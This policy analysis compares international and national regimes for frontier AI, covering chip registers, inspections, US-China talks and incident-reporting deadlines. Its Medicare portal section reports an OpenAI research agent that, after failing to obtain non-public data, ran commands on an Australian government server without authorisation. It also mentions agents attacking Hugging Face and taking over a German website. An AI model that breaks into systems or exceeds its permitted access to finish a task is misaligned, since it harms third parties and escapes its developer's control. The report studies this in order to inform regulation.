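Each country would first regulate its own developers. A company would notify its government before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and later submit a risk assessment. Operators of large data centres would report how customers used their chips. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could eventually refuse permission to release it.

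An International AI Agency would then check whether these national systems worked. Belfield expects it to grow out of the existing network of safety institutes, start with joint evaluations and work up to inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would help countries share the benefits of the technology. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Each of these chips would have its own number in a register, and inspectors would check a random sample for missing chips.

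Random checks can be surprisingly effective. If a country has 100,000 registered chips and has secretly diverted 1,000 of them, an inspector who looks for 300 at random will find at least one missing with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95, or 95 per cent.

A diversion of that size would not matter much at first. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The 1,000 missing chips would need

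10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or about eight years, to train a model at the threshold. To finish in 100 days, the country would need about 29,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. But the sample can only reveal missing chips that somebody registered. A factory that never reported its output would be the equivalent of Iraq's undeclared sites.

Belfield argues that suppliers could enforce such an agreement because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He concedes that the scheme would be much less effective if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

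Current American policy is a more immediate obstacle. The United States already denies China its best chips, but it does this to stay ahead and gives China no way to earn them through good safety practice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that China had ordered few because it was building its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That month the Commerce Department also tightened limits on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. China has no reason to admit inspectors in return for chips that Washington will refuse to sell anyway. A later offer will also be worth less to China as it produces more of its own chips.

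### Whether China would take part

Chinese President Xi Jinping said in Washington in September that countries should ensure that AI's development "is always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These statements do not commit China to letting foreigners test its models, and neither does its support for common technical standards within the UN.

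In China, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register the model. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published in 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out how to test such a model. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

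China has the numerical performance thresholds that the EU Code leaves out, but they mostly apply to what a chatbot says. The first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A model could pass every test and still be very good at breaking into computers. The second edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, addresses the risks of losing control of AI and of AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test that a model must pass.

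Chinese companies and researchers have since endorsed something closer to the European approach. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international organisation in Beijing with close ties to the Chinese government, recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the possible harm is widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to take over, roll back or shut down a system. Contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, as well as Britain's BSI and the French non-profit SaferAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who co-led the project, also chairs the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act. The document isn't an official Chinese position and leaves the level of each threshold open, but it suggests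 that Chinese and European experts could agree on much of the procedure.

China's cooperation with the United States on AI has started with how to handle incidents. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on the incident hotline, which both have a selfish reason to want. If an escaped American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has warned that it is unclear how either side would reassure the other (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

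Before the US-China incident channel can work, it needs a standard for what counts as an incident and when one is serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. He told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that both would need technical staff to run the channel. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

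Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could be the start of a common test method. Afterwards he instead announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. It did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he continued to denounce "globalist regulation" in public.

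China will probably take part in work on definitions, incident notices and voluntary test methods, since it already does similar work at ISO and none of this requires showing anyone a model. It is much less likely to accept foreign inspection while the United States treats AI as a race and restricts chip exports to win it. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, but it is one of the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". American developers would be no easier to inspect, because their government rejects global regulation altogether.

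### What each venue can offer or withhold

| Venue | What it can offer or withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Access to its market; fines; legal certainty for companies that follow its standards | Companies can delay or limit releases in Europe; Washington may retaliate |
| ISO, IEC and ITU | Certificates and a good reputation | They cannot punish a company that ignores them |
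| Proposed UN institution | Public recognition; access to chips if the supplier states agreed | It controls neither markets nor chips |
| United States | Chips, export permission, federal contracts and protection from lawsuits | It can use the same powers for political or commercial ends |
| China | Permission to operate in China; state contracts | It has little influence over developers that sell nothing there |
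| Planned Standards Authority | Reputation; membership that customers or insurers may require | Members can leave and keep selling |

Market access is the strongest incentive that countries without a frontier developer can use. It works best on companies that have offices, customers and bank accounts there. A Chinese developer that earns nothing in Europe and lets anyone download its model has little to lose by ignoring European rules, though European companies that build products on the model still have to obey European law.

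Access to chips could be used to influence developers almost anywhere, but the United States and a handful of suppliers control it. As long as Washington reserves chips for its allies and customers, access will depend more on alignment with the United States than on safety.

Governments can set conditions on the AI they buy without a treaty. For example, health ministries in several countries could ask for the same independent test report before they buy a model. Buyers can also misuse this power, as Anthropic argued when the Pentagon barred defence contractors from using its technology.

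Protection from lawsuits appeals mainly to developers that fear American courts. It would matter little to a company whose victims can't sue it. It also limits the ability of people who are harmed to sue, so a legislature should offer it only to developers that follow a demanding standard.

Reputation is the only incentive that every venue can offer. It matters to companies that sell to banks and hospitals, whose staff have to justify their choice of supplier. But Meta refused to sign the European Code and stayed in business in Europe, and OpenAI had signed it and held an ISO certificate when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

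Governments can put more pressure on developers by setting the same requirements. Canada alone, with about 40 million people, could hardly persuade a reluctant developer to run an expensive test. If the EU, Japan and South Korea also required it, a developer that refused would lose access to a market of about 665 million people.

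## What it costs to have several rule books at once

Most jurisdictions that regulate frontier AI are writing their own rules. If Canada, the EU, Japan and South Korea all required the same test, a developer could run it once. People disagree about how much harm having separate rules does.

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) describe companies that can't tell which rules apply to them abroad or whom to hire to check their compliance. They also warn of venue shopping, in which a company picks the jurisdiction whose rules suit it best. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google would gain from having fewer rules to follow. But Faveri and colleagues also acknowledge that copying an existing rule, though simpler, entrenches its faults, and that a government that writes its own may improve on the original even as it adds to the confusion.

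Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* argues that a patchwork of standards can itself cause harm across borders. One of its examples is cancer-detection software trained on patients in rich countries, which misdiagnoses people elsewhere. A common standard might help those patients, but their problem is the lack of an adequate standard, not a conflict between several.

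The argument for letting rules vary starts from how little is known about what works. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026), points out that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. It presents California's SB 53 as a partial solution, because the law lets developers design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

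### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. On 18 June, US time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

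The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the breach only when it searched back through billions of test and training runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the impact "low". Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating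 the facts".

The table shows how four rule books apply to this breach. The dates in the last column assume that OpenAI's reporting period began on 12 August.

| Rule book | Status in August 2026 | Would the breach count? | Who receives the report | Deadline | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for companies that signed, including OpenAI | Arguable | The Commission's AI Office | 5 days after the developer learns that its model was involved | 17 August |
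| California's SB 53 | In force | Probably not | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | Hypothetical: takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably not | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 15 August |
| Australian AI Standards | Hypothetical: announced in November, no draft law yet | Probably | The Australian government | "Rapidly", with no starting point defined | Unknown |

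The EU Code's five-day deadline applies to a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the Code takes its definition of a serious incident from the AI Act, which requires one of the following: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reading program files on a statistics server doesn't clearly amount to any of these. The Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, but it is unclear here, as it was with the Hugging Face attack, whether the Act covers internal tests.

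OpenAI's other reports don't settle where the EU's threshold lies. The company reported the Hugging Face attack, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) says it filed no report about RubyGems, an online software registry that independent researchers say its agents targeted in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claims. OpenAI's agents also turned a German website into their own message board. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reports that OpenAI notified the Commission about this, while Euractiv says it did not.

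Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts that OpenAI filed the report but doubts that the Act required it. He notes that under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case.

California's law is narrower. It counts four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
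- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in Australia, and no published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has since asked the state to extend the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach closely fits that description, which suggests that OpenAI also sees a gap in the current law. California can still use more general laws against a developer. In November its attorney general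 sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under a law on unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

New York's law would probably not have covered the Medicare breach either, because its four kinds of incident, as listed in Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, are nearly the same as California's. The largest difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul nevertheless said the law created a "unified benchmark" with California.

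A shorter deadline doesn't always produce an earlier report, because deadlines can start at different points. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the law before its final amendments, New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If OpenAI had determined this only on 10 September, it could have waited until 13 September to report. Under the EU Code, the deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. A developer that doesn't know all the facts must still send an initial report and state what is missing.

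Australia's planned standards would require companies to notify the government of incidents such as "misaligned behavior", according to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. An agent that breaks into a server to complete a research task would almost certainly qualify. But Piper Alderman notes that the government has not yet defined an incident or specified what reporting one "rapidly" means.

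If the Medicare breach had counted under both rule books in force, OpenAI would have had to report it to Brussels and Sacramento. But neither the EU Code nor SB 53 obliges a developer to tell the organisation that its agent broke into. Only better monitoring, not any of the reporting deadlines, could have shortened the 55 days in which OpenAI didn't know about the breach.

More uniform rules would not necessarily have closed the gap this breach exposed, though critics of divergent rules could cite it as the kind they fear. California and New York define an incident in largely the same way, so both states' rules probably don't cover the breach. The EU text was drafted separately, and it at least gives a regulator grounds to argue that the breach counted as an incident.

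### How the definitions compare

The main texts on frontier safety differ most on which models they cover and what counts as an incident. They differ less on which risks are unacceptable, because nearly all of them let the developer decide.

| Text | Which models | Serious incident | Unacceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights duties | The developer's own criteria, which the AI Office can contest |
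| SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Four kinds, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | The developer's own thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines |
| RAISE Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Nearly the same four kinds | Similar to California |
| Australian AI Standards | "The most sophisticated models", with no measure yet | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |
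| Company safety frameworks | The company's own models, with extra safeguards above certain capabilities | Varies; some set up reporting channels | The company's own thresholds |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | No threshold | Reporting not explicitly covered | The organisation's own criteria |

Because the computing thresholds differ, the EU would presume that the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example poses systemic risk, but the Californian and New York laws would not cover it unless its developer used nearly three times as much computing power.

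The definitions of harm also differ. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's network and one patient died, the developer would have to report the death to the AI Office within ten days. It would probably not have to tell California, because the criminal controlled the model and the harm was far below the state's threshold for a catastrophe.

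The texts are much more alike on how a company should manage risk. Ziosi and colleagues compared five companies' frameworks with ISO's risk standards and found that both sets of documents provide for identifying risks, judging them against criteria, reducing them and updating the rules. Both also make senior people responsible. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 give this responsibility to top management and distinguish managing risk from overseeing the managers. OpenAI's framework follows this pattern, with a board committee that oversees the work, and the EU Code makes the same distinction.

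Each kind of text could also fill gaps in the others. ISO's standards require a company to allocate enough staff and money to managing risk, which most company frameworks leave vague. Some companies' frameworks provide for reporting incidents, which the ISO risk standards don't explicitly cover. The Code requires both. A common standard for risk management would require little change from developers, because much of it would describe what the existing texts already share. Agreeing on a definition of an incident would be harder, and agreeing on how much risk to accept would be harder still.

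### Ways of joining rule books

Separate rule-setters can reduce duplicated work without adopting a single text. The simplest way is a mapping document, which shows where a requirement in one text corresponds to a requirement in another. METR (2025) published an outline of a developer's safety framework and marked the parts it derived from particular measures in the EU Code. In 2023 the governments of Singapore and the United States mapped Singapore's AI testing framework, AI Verify, to NIST's guidance on managing AI risk, so a company that already follows one can see what the other adds. But a mapping document has no legal force, and whoever writes it has to interpret both texts (METR notes where it has done so).

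Mutual recognition of tests saves more work. Since 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has required its members to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory used the agreed test methods and followed the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have joined the system. National authorities inspect the laboratories, and teams from other countries check the inspectors. The OECD estimates that the system saves governments and companies more than 300 million euros a year.

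Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical, which makes the system a good model for frontier AI. Australia could accept a British test of how well a model breaks into networks and still set its own limit on what developers may release. Governments have no publicly known agreement yet to accept each other's frontier AI tests in this way, though the joint exercises by safety institutes are a first step. Frontier tests can become useless within months, whereas chemical tests change slowly, so governments would have to recognise a laboratory's competence and let the tests change.

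Common measurement methods require less trust, because nobody has to accept another country's result. Security teams around the world rate software flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and users of the scale can set different limits. In the payment-card industry, a shop generally fails an outside scan of its systems if the scan finds a flaw rated 4.0 or higher, but a hospital could choose another number. A similar scale for AI incidents would let Australia and California compare cases even if they set different thresholds for reporting them.

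Work on common incident forms has begun. The European Commission (2025) proposes in draft guidance on high-risk systems that reporting align with the OECD's common framework wherever possible. It has also published a template for incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. If other governments accepted the same template, a developer could send one report to all of them on the first day of an incident.

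A law can also accept compliance with another jurisdiction's rules in place of its own. Since 1991 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has let large Canadian companies sell securities to Americans with a prospectus that follows Canadian rules, though the companies remain liable in the United States if they mislead investors. New York's AI law has a narrower provision, which lets the state's new AI office approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The provision has had no effect because the law isn't yet in force and Congress has passed no frontier safety law. It also covers only federal rules, so a report that meets the EU Code would not satisfy New York's requirements.

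### One wrong threshold or a choice of weak ones

Separate regulators can keep a harmful product out of one country even when others allow it, as happened with thalidomide. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already on the market in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States. If a single world authority had approved thalidomide, many more American children would have been harmed, and doctors would have had no untreated country for comparison.

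A single threshold for frontier models could fail in the same way. If a global body wrongly decided that models with a certain level of skill in biology were safe to release, every developer that followed the rule could make the same mistake at once. The mistake might also take longer to notice, since no stricter regulator would be asking for more evidence. A threshold that was too strict could keep a useful medical model from everyone, and nobody would see what patients had lost.

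Whether several regulators protect people better than one depends on which of them a developer has to obey. Take three regulators that each have a 20 per cent chance of setting a threshold too low, and assume that their mistakes are independent. If a developer must satisfy all three before it releases a model anywhere, the public is unprotected only when all three are wrong:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

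If the developer can choose one regulator and always picks the most lenient, a single mistake is enough:

1 − 0.8^3 = 0.49, or 49 per cent.

A single global regulator would leave the public unprotected 20 per cent of the time. In reality, regulators copy one another and rely on the same research, so both of the other figures would move towards 20 per cent. Having to satisfy all three regulators also makes it more likely that at least one will hold back a safe model.

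A developer has more freedom to choose which rules apply to it when they depend on something it can move, such as where it trains or tests a model, than when they depend on where its customers are. New York's law covers frontier models developed or operated in the state, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so a company can't avoid it just by moving its engineers to Texas. Australia's plan would cover OpenAI, but not a foreign laboratory with no Australian business, even if that laboratory's agent broke into the same portal.

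Mutual recognition can make it easier to shop for a lenient regime. A European certificate for a medical device is valid throughout the EU, and manufacturers can choose which approved organisation issues it. In 2012 the British Medical Journal and the Daily Telegraph reported that some of these organisations were willing to approve an invented hip implant with a dangerous design. If governments recognise one another's AI tests, they will need to inspect the testers, as OECD members do for chemical testing, and stop accepting results from any that prove careless.

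The thalidomide example also applies less well to AI dangers that cross borders than to medicines. Kelsey could protect Americans by keeping a pill off the American market, but closing a market doesn't keep out an engineered virus or an escaped AI agent. Everyone's safety from such dangers depends partly on the rules in the most lenient country with a frontier developer. The case for a common minimum is therefore much stronger for these dangers than for, say, a chatbot's advice to its users, where each country can apply its own rule and mostly bear the consequences itself.

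A common minimum would still let governments experiment with stricter rules. From January 2027, they will be able to compare California, which gives developers 15 days to report an incident, with New York, which gives them 72 hours. Other governments can choose the longer deadline if New York receives hurried reports full of mistakes, or the shorter one if it receives useful warnings that reach California too late. The comparison will be informative only because the two states define an incident in nearly the same way. Australia could add a third deadline, but inventing its own definition would make the results much harder to interpret.
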